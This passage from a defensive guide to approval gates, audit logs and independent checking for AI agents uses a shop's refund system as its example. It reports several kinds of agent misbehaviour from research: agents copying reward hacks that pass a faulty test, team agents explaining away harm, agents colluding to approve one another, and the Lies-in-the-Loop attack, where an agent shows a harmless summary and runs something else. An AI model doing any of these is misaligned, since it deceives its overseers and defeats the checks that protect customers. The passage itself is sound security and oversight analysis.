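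Six of the 54 ordinary tasks passed the gate but were then refused, because the gate permitted work in some folders that the sandbox did not. Jing had originally counted 11 refusals, but five of them were read-only actions that the test had wrongly treated as changes to files.

### What happened when models policed themselves

Jing also gave three models a prompt requiring approval before any dangerous action and asked them to judge 150 of the cases, five times each. Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Even with the sampling temperature set to zero, each model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

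The scoring may make these percentages look worse than they would be in practice. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would grant its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its calls, and an attentive supervisor might have refused many of the dangerous ones. The gate was scored the same way, so the scoring doesn't favour either side, but the results are most relevant to systems in which no person answers approval requests.

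The models also judged a smaller sample of cases than the gate did, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Approvals for one exact action, used once

In Jing's first version, an approval covered only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval to run a file, replace its contents and then run it. In a test with seven such substitutions, two deleted a decoy file.

Jing fixed this by tying the approval to the exact bytes. When the gate approves a file with contents b, it stores the hash h(b), which in practice changes whenever the contents do. Just before running a file with contents b′, the executor computes the hash again and goes ahead only if

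h(b′) = h(b) and the approval is unused.

None of the seven substitutions ran after the fix. In the wider benchmark, the system blocked 90.3% of tampering attempts with the executor's check, up from 61.3% without it.

Jing made approvals single-use because of another failure. The system had blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and after the change it blocked them all. The executor itself marks an approval as used, because if a separate clean-up step did this and failed, the approval would remain valid.

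A supervisor's approval in the shop should likewise be for a specific order, amount, card and idempotency key, not for an instruction such as "refund Ben". If any of these details changes, the approval no longer applies. A single-use approval should allow one payment rather than one attempt to contact the bank, so that the supervisor doesn't have to approve the same refund again after a lost connection.

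### What the tests found

Jing's code had four defects, including reusable approvals and swapped files. Testing revealed all four, which a design review had missed. One was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of two kinds. The feature didn't work, but in the overall results it looked strict.

The remaining defect affected the log. When several processes wrote to it at once, some records disappeared:

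- 9.66% with two writers
- 21.93% with four
- 31.32% with eight

A lock that allowed one writer at a time eliminated the losses in further tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. An auditor who doesn't know about such losses may conclude that an action never happened. Software that reads the log can also silently skip damaged lines, as Jing's did, so the system needs a separate check that counts them.

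Jing worked alone and tested everything on one Windows computer. The 7.7% figure also relies on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 suitable attacks against the real sandbox, 5 (7.6%) had an effect, but the model had not predicted success for any of those five, so the two percentages are close partly by luck. A direct comparison is stronger evidence that the sandbox matters. Of 88 attacks tried with and without it, 45 ran only when it was off.

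### Agents that approve one another

Jing excluded collusion between agents from the tests. The security company Kovrr warns that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

Suppose the shop has a refund agent, a customer-service agent and an approval agent. The refund agent can't approve a refund of 150 euros, so it asks the customer-service agent to get the case confirmed. That agent tells the approval agent that the shop has reviewed the claim, and the approval agent accepts this. The log lists three agents and every permission check passes, but the only evidence any of them used was the customer's email. Kovrr warns that agents with modest permissions can together carry out an action that none of them was authorised to take, and a review of each agent's permissions won't reveal it.

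People with several computer accounts create a similar problem. Simon and Zurko's solution is to group the accounts that belong to each user and separate duties between users, not accounts. For agents, let o(a) be the person or team that controls agent a. The dynamic rule then becomes

o(p(s, c)) ≠ o(p(s′, c)).

If one team runs all the shop's agents, this rule prevents them from approving each other's refunds, so the request goes to the supervisor. A shop that still wants an approval agent could have a different team control it. That agent should read the stored proposal and the order database directly instead of relying on the refund agent's summary.

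### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Dividing work between agents can even make the result less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at $1,000 or less.

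The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27, which brings the average cost to $1,445. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation. The table shows how far a team's average safety score fell below a single agent's, in percentage points.

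| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing each agent separately or by testing the team on a different task.

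Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software. When they did notice that it missed sick patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. This behavior is partly a side effect of following instructions, since each programmer was assigned only one module.

Srinivasan and colleagues checked this explanation statistically. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored an average of 24 points higher than a team across the models. The gap fell to 4 points after they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, seen harm and tried to fix it. The same adjustment reduced the gap on the news task only slightly, from 12 points to 10. The researchers observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours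 caused the gap.

### Which remedies helped the teams

Neither a group chat nor review reliably helped. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing each other and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and reject unsafe work. Adding an approval agent to each step of a company's process would be a similar arrangement, so these results are a reason not to rely on it.

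Combining two other measures worked best. The manager wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements, and one programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. Together, these measures raised the average sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team, compared with a 24-point gain from using a single agent. On the news task, they raised the score by 8.5 points, compared with 12 for a single agent. A similar combination helped teams of Claude Opus 4.1 write more ethical consulting proposals. The study tested only Anthropic models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

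The safety lead's broad permissions conflict with least privilege. In the shop, an agent responsible for the whole refund process could instead have access to every record and be able to stop payments but not make them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with these limits, and the reviewers' poor results suggest that it might be less effective than one with broad permissions.

### How cheating spreads through a team

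A team member can also weaken a control by setting an example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete honestly.

Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of one another's earlier work, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

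In the opening round, when the record was still empty and gave agents no example to follow, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The agents apparently took this description of the checking software as permission to break the rule.

Agents can copy a cheat they see in the record even after a reviewer has rejected it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work in the record also cheated. When the work had first been accepted, adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

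Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, 20% of agents cheated after a chat message named the faulty test and the rule. When the same message came after the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated. In another experiment without such labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Placing an honest agent's note in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

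Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for 14 of the 17 experiments and planted the first cheat in most of them, so the exact rates may not apply to other models or kinds of work.

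Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before it is accepted. In the shop, software could check a refund against the bank's and carrier's records before marking it "approved" anywhere other agents can read. It could also keep rejected proposals in the auditor's log and out of the agents' shared record, so that other agents can't see and copy them. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

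## Why two model-based checkers are not independent

Suppose the shop adds an approval agent that a different team controls and that reads the order database itself. The refund agent can no longer complete a large refund alone. But if both agents run on the same language model, the approver may accept the bad refunds the refund agent proposes. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which supposedly separate components fail on the same input for a shared reason.

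### How often both checkers miss a fault

Let p be the probability that a checker misses a fault, such as a claim for a kettle that never broke. If two checkers have the same p, both miss the fault with probability

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive this relationship from the definition of covariance. The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the extra risk from shared misses. For p = 0.10:

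| ρ | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% |

If a clerk and a supervisor each approve one in 100 bad refunds, they will both approve the same bad refund one time in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but about one time in 200 if their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5.

More checkers don't solve the problem. If n checkers all have the same correlation with one another, the variance of their average error is

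p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

As n grows, the variance of the checkers' average error approaches ρp(1 − p), because averaging cancels the errors that checkers make separately but leaves the shared ones. Two independent checkers have a variance of p(1 − p)/2, which equals that limit when ρ = 0.5. Even a thousand checkers with that correlation are therefore equivalent to at most two independent ones. In general, n checkers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ.

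The chance that every checker misses depends on why they miss together. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which a shared cause makes all the checkers miss with probability γ, and otherwise each misses independently with probability q. Then k checkers all miss with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. If each checker's overall miss rate p is 0.10 and the correlation ρ between two checkers' misses is 0.5, γ is about 5.3% and q is 5%. A second checker reduces the chance that all miss from 10% to 5.5%, but a third reduces it only to about 5.3%, and adding more cannot bring it below γ.

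Real panels of models come close to these limits. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the first five brought almost no benefit. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, 21 judges with an average correlation of 0.36 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

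### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the outputs decides the result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the method's assumption that the programs would fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification for a missile-launch decision, without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

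The programmers worked independently, but their errors were correlated. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers did not help develop the system, managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check, and financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they license the same model.

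*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the standard to agents. For technical independence, the checking agent must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. For managerial independence, the software that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the checker. The paper replaces financial independence with a requirement that the checker's objective not depend on the builder's success. An approval agent that the shop rewards for closing tickets would not meet this requirement.

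### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 models, with each model writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200-case entrance test. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. But on 429 of the inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

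Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of faulty programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs the programs came from different agent systems.

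Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could outvote it. But some groups of three still failed on 419 inputs because at least two members made the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models, most of them small or older than today's best. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

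### Two agents on the same mission

These experiments compared finished programs, whereas *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured agents on retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code determined whether each had followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, another model from Mistral, or one from Google. Each pairing completed 6,000 missions.

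| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B (other vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

With two copies of one model, the correlation was 0.92, and both agents failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for one agent weakened the association significantly. Choosing that model from a different vendor brought no consistent further improvement.

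In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second's, so the table overstates how much the models share blind spots. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran agents side by side, with neither seeing the other's output, and still found strong associations in every arrangement. The models were small and failed often, and the second agent was doing its own part of the job instead of reviewing the first agent's work, so the rates can't be used to predict how many bad refunds an approver would miss.

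A stronger first agent made joint failures much rarer, but the two agents' failures were still not independent. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the first agent failed in 1.7% of missions and the second in 5.9%. They failed together in 33 of 1,901 missions, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The first agent also handed its work to the second here, so some of the 33 were probably mistakes that the first agent passed on.

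### Models reviewing one another's code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested review directly, with much newer models. They collected wrong implementations that coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Hidden tests written by human developers determined which implementations were correct.

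On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The table shows four of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra caught more bad code mainly because it rejected more code overall, both correct and incorrect.

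Authorship affected the verdicts even though the reviewers didn't know who had written the code. The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong code. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct code, so they were more lenient with their own work but no better at judging it. The seven reviewers from other companies accepted 77–95% of all the wrong code, so using them instead would not have solved the problem. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference between how they treated their own code and other models' code.

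These cases were difficult by design. The author had already checked its own work and found nothing wrong, so the obvious mistakes were gone. A reviewer would catch a larger share of the errors in a first draft. In the shop, though, the approver would likewise see only refunds the refund agent had found acceptable.

### Better models make fewer errors but share more of them

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some questions may have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would produce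 agreement without shared training.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model infer a teammate's intentions. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single copy was wrong 32% of the time and all three were wrong together 16% of the time. With Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 11% and 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together only 3.4% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 0.15% with Claude Opus 5.5. When one copy of the weaker model was wrong, all three were wrong about half the time, compared with about four times in five for the stronger model. The stronger model is clearly the better choice, but adding copies of it helps less.

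### Three reasons for failing together

Models make the same errors partly because they learned from similar data. According to Ghanem, a model that tends to produce a certain flaw also tends to treat that flaw as normal and not report it. Models from different vendors can share this tendency because much of their training data is the same public text and code.

Checkers can also make the same mistake because they share context. If the refund agent reads "two kettles, one broken" and writes "both kettles broken" in its summary, an approver that reads the summary will repeat the mistake even if it uses a different model. An injected instruction in an email can also mislead both if they both read it.

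Some inputs are simply hard for everyone. Suppose each of two checkers misses 40% of the faults in the hardest fifth of cases and 2.5% of the rest, which comes to 10% overall. Even if they have nothing in common and err independently within each group, they both miss

0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.25%

of faults, over three times the 1% that independence predicts. This corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect mathematically in 1985. In Ghanem's version, b(x) is the probability that the builder makes an error on input x, and t(x) is the probability that the checker misses it. The chance that an error gets past both is

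E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E is an average over all inputs. The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both.

These causes are hard to tell apart in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated grader. Shared training could explain this, but so could overly literal reading, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data were insufficient to distinguish between them.

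Ghanem suggests a test for a particular pair. The shop could plant known errors in sample refunds and compare how often the approver misses them with how often it misses the refund agent's own errors. If it misses 10% of the planted errors and 40% of the agent's, their failures coincide four times as often as they would if they were independent. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the agent's, or the ratio would partly reflect the difference in difficulty.

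### Which remedy works for which cause

| Remedy | Shared training | Shared context | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | Partly | No, if it reads the same text | Little effect |
| Withholding the author's reasoning | No | Yes, except for the original input | Little effect |
| A deterministic test | Yes, for faults it covers | Yes, if it doesn't rely on the author's interpretation | Only if a record or rule settles the question |
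| A person | Mostly | Yes, if they judge before seeing the model's verdict | Partly, since they can seek more evidence |

An approver from another vendor may share fewer of the agent's errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting helped more when they mixed models. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a difference in vendor is a poor guide to independence. If the other model is weaker, the lost accuracy can also outweigh the benefit of diversity. The shop should compare candidate approvers on mistakes the refund agent has actually made.

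**Withholding the author's reasoning.** Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them. Those tests detected 85.1% of 46 planted faults on average. A second copy of the same model, which never saw the builder's tests or conversation, wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code. Its tests detected 95.4%.

In one service, the builder had correctly tied idempotency keys to the user but never tested this, so its tests missed a fault that tied them to the login session. The second copy sometimes caught the fault, but it also had extra chances to strengthen its tests, so its fresh context may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 in the same role detected 85.1% of faults, no more than the builder's own tests, but with only one model from each provider, this could reflect the model's ability as much as its vendor.

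The separate checker also made mistakes. Even after the researchers fixed an error in how they ran the tests, its tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

A deterministic test, such as code that compares a refund with the price in the order database, can't share a model's misreading of an email. The protection is weaker if a model wrote the test, because the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the code it checks. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake.

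Tests from outside the agent were more useful. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of 20 programming requests, each building on earlier work. On average, agents working alone got every request right in 51% of the series. This rose to 59% when agents were told once that verification had failed and had one chance to repair each failed request. For two models tested further, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details. The shop's payment software should therefore return the reason for a refusal, such as "amount exceeds price paid", at least for ordinary errors.

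Human reviewers have different blind spots from models, though they find some of the same cases hard. Ghanem argues that only a person can decide what the rules should require, which matters when every check follows the same mistaken rule. But reviewers lose much of their independence if they see the model's verdict before forming their own.

### What a second model still contributes

A partly independent second checker can be worth adding. At p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, it reduces missed faults from 10% to 5.5%. *SynthAVE*'s panel also beat each of its 21 individual judges, even though together they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The proportional reduction is much smaller when each checker misses most of the faults that reach it. At p = 0.80 and the same correlation, a second checker only reduces missed faults from 80% to 72%.

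If either checker can block a refund, honest customers also face more refusals. Suppose each checker wrongly refuses 10% of honest refunds, again with a correlation of 0.5. Together they refuse 14.5% of them, compared with 19% if their errors were independent. Correlation therefore reduces false alarms but increases missed faults.

The shop can limit the inconvenience by sending disagreements to the supervisor instead of refusing the refund. In the first example, with p = 0.10, the two checkers would disagree on 9% of faulty refunds. They would both accept another 5.5%, and their verdicts would not distinguish these from honest claims.

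The average correlation gives little reassurance against an attacker. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an injection that takes over an agent also tends to deceive a checker from the same model family. A dishonest customer can also keep rewriting an email until both models accept it. The shop should therefore set its refund limits as if the second model might approve every fraudulent request that the first approves.

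## Human approval and audit records

The last check on an expensive action, such as a refund, is usually a person, because people make different mistakes from language models. An approval gate is software that makes this check compulsory. When the agent proposes an action that needs approval, the run stops and the framework saves its state. A named person reviews the action and accepts or refuses it. If that person doesn't respond, the action is refused.

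*HGC* (2026) presents a design for companies that switch between agent providers. The software returns allow, deny or wait for each proposal, and sends nothing while the result is "wait". Like Jing's executor, it checks the approval again just before it acts. It also checks that the agent still has the authority to make the request.

### An expense claim with three approvals

Microsoft gives an example of such a gate in its Agent Framework, for repaying an employee's expenses:

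1. The first step turns the claim into an approval request.
2. A node called a request port pauses the run until the manager answers.
3. The manager's software can look up pending requests at one web address and post the answer to another.
4. The next step sends the claim to two more request ports at once, one for the budget and one for compliance.
5. A barrier holds the run until both answers arrive, and the last step pays the employee.

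The employee waits for the manager and then for the slower of the two finance reviewers. Microsoft's durable version of the framework saves progress after each step, so completed steps are kept if the server restarts while the manager is on holiday.

The example leaves important work to the developer. The arrows between the steps have no conditions, so the workflow takes the same path whether the manager says yes or no, and a later step has to check the answer. The sample answer contains a decision and a comment but no name, so a company would need to add a login and record who answered. The example also sets no deadline, so a run can wait forever, in which case no money is paid but the employee never gets a decision.

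### Silence, and prompts people can live with

Treating silence as refusal applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Bernstein's *Approval cards*, the documentation for a tool that posts approval requests in a chat, describes how to enforce a deadline. If someone presses "approve" too late, the software records a refusal with the reason "expired". It checks the deadline against the clock kept with the audit log, so an old button still visible in the chat cannot approve the request.

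Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar default for unattended runs. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, if no permission mode is set, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding*, a design document from a website management system, extends the principle to record-keeping. The software makes a change only if it can record the approval, but a refusal takes effect even if it can't be recorded.

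For the shop, an unanswered approval request should block the payment without rejecting the customer's claim. If Ben's 150-euro coffee machine really is broken, he shouldn't lose his refund because the supervisor was ill. The ticket can go to another employee.

Psychological acceptability, another of the 1975 principles, is harder to achieve. People must be able to use the protection routinely and correctly, but an approval gate can interrupt them hundreds of times a day.

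### How often people approve, and how much they catch

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Users may still be reading the requests and approving so many because most are harmless. They do refuse some proposals, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

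Anthropic also reports a direct test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

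The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing these approval requests with an automated check. The decline within sessions is still good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar requests.

Many users had already found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

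### Eight hours of review a day

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a day and sends 5% of them to a supervisor, who takes one minute over each:

10,000 × 0.05 × 1 minute = 500 minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes.

One supervisor would need more than a full working day without a break to review all 500 claims, and would reach the fiftieth in the first hour. If 10 of the 500 were fraudulent, a supervisor who caught them at the testers' rates would catch fewer than one a day. A supervisor whose main job is checking refunds would probably do better than a tester busy writing code, but the shop should test this by planting some false claims among the real ones.

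### Asking less often

The shop could raise the approval limit. If a limit of 200 euros halved the number of requests, the work would fall to 4 hours and 10 minutes, but the agent could pay a false claim of 199 euros without anyone looking at it.

A coding agent can reduce approval requests by working in a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed 15 commercial systems that ask for approval during a run. Most ask about individual commands or calls, but OpenAI's Codex allows actions inside its sandbox and asks only when an action would cross the boundary. This works well for editing project files but doesn't help with refunds, because every payment requires an action outside the sandbox.

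### Approving a whole plan

Reviewing one plan can replace dozens of decisions about individual commands. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they notice, because a developer may reject a plan for being slow or badly designed. A person also approves a plan before the agent has read most of the data. For example, they might approve "Refund the customer as requested" before the agent opens an email that directs the refund to a thief's account.

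The shop gains little from this approach because its plan is the same for every ticket. A person approved that plan once, when the shop adopted the state machine. The 500 daily decisions are about the facts of individual claims, not the plan.

### Letting a classifier choose what needs a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a model checks the agent's risky actions before they run. Fixed rules first allow harmless actions, such as reading files. The model checks every other action quickly, and if it doesn't allow the action, it does a slower check in which it reasons before answering. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must ask the user, and if no user is present, the run ends.

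The table shows how often dangerous actions got through in Anthropic's published tests.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, earlier test | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier test | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
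| Auto mode, after improvements | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |

In the earlier tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 calls from ordinary work. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

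Human review added very little in the test with planted commands. Auto mode missed 116 of them, and the testers caught only 6 of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in these sessions. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work involved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

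The classifier is itself a language model, so it may make the same errors as the agent. To reduce the context they share, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations and the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier with a plausible excuse. Adding the withheld material also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

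The shop can't copy this design directly because, as with model-written policies, the messages would come from a customer who may be lying. A refund classifier should work from the stored proposal and the order records, and the 100-euro rule should apply even if the classifier labels a claim safe. The classifier would be most useful for flagging suspicious claims below the limit, which no supervisor currently sees.

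### What the person sees and what runs

Even an attentive supervisor can approve the wrong action if the request describes it inaccurately. Many coding agents write the summary that the user approves. In 2025, the security company Checkmarx described an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a compromised agent shows a harmless summary and runs something else. The agent can also add text that pushes the dangerous part of a command off the screen.

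Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets four conditions for a trustworthy request:

- Trusted software describes the action by examining the action itself, never by repeating the agent's summary.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, even when the command disguises them.
- The person sees and answers the request through a channel the agent can't alter or use.
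- The approval covers only the action shown. As in Jing's system, a hash of the action enforces this.

In Weng's example, the agent's summary of a command reads "Apply the recommended editor settings". The trusted software decodes the encoded text in the command and warns the user that the command downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it.

Weng built the parts that analyse commands and check the hash, but only assumed a secure channel and complete mediation. The prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 known ways to abuse ordinary programs. The 10.0% it let pass silently all used programs on its list of trusted tools. The prototype asks about anything it can't classify, and it marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal commands as impossible to inspect, so an accurate display can worsen approval fatigue. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce these requests but let through more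 abuse.

Approvers who see the exact command can still miss an attack if the command runs a file. Kelly, writing for the company Waxell, describes data from a game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. Players missed 28.4% of ordinary attempts to steal data, but 52.5% of attacks inside a script with a familiar name. Both rates would probably be higher in real work, because about a third of the game's commands were threats and the players knew it was a test.

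*Shall We Approve?* (2026) bases approval on what a command does. The system runs the command, records effects such as access to passwords, and gives the report to a model that decides whether to keep the changes. This works for file changes that software can discard, but the shop can't make a payment just to test its effects.

Refunds are easier to describe than shell commands because they have a few fixed fields. Ordinary code can fill in the approval request from the stored proposal and the order database: "150 euros to the original card for order 4502, no earlier refunds." The supervisor may also need Ben's email to judge the claim, and the screen should clearly mark it as the customer's words.

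The facts can also change after approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent, because the same approved call can have a different effect later. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of cancelling the unshipped items in an order. Business rules determine which items qualify, how much to refund and what must stay unchanged. The approval covers that result and can be used only once. In the shop, if another clerk refunds Ben 50 euros while the request is waiting, the software should cancel the request and ask the supervisor again.

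### What an audit record must contain

An audit record should let someone who wasn't present work out what happened and who was responsible. For Ben's refund, it would include:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Identities | Refund agent, the team that runs it, and the supervisor, each under its own name |
| Exact action | 150 euros to the original card for order 4502, with the idempotency key |
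| Evidence | Hashes of the email, the order record and the full prompt |
| Software | Versions of the model, instructions and payment rules, and the sampling settings |
| Decision | Rule that required approval, the request as displayed, the answer and the time |
| Result | The bank's confirmation, refusal or timeout |

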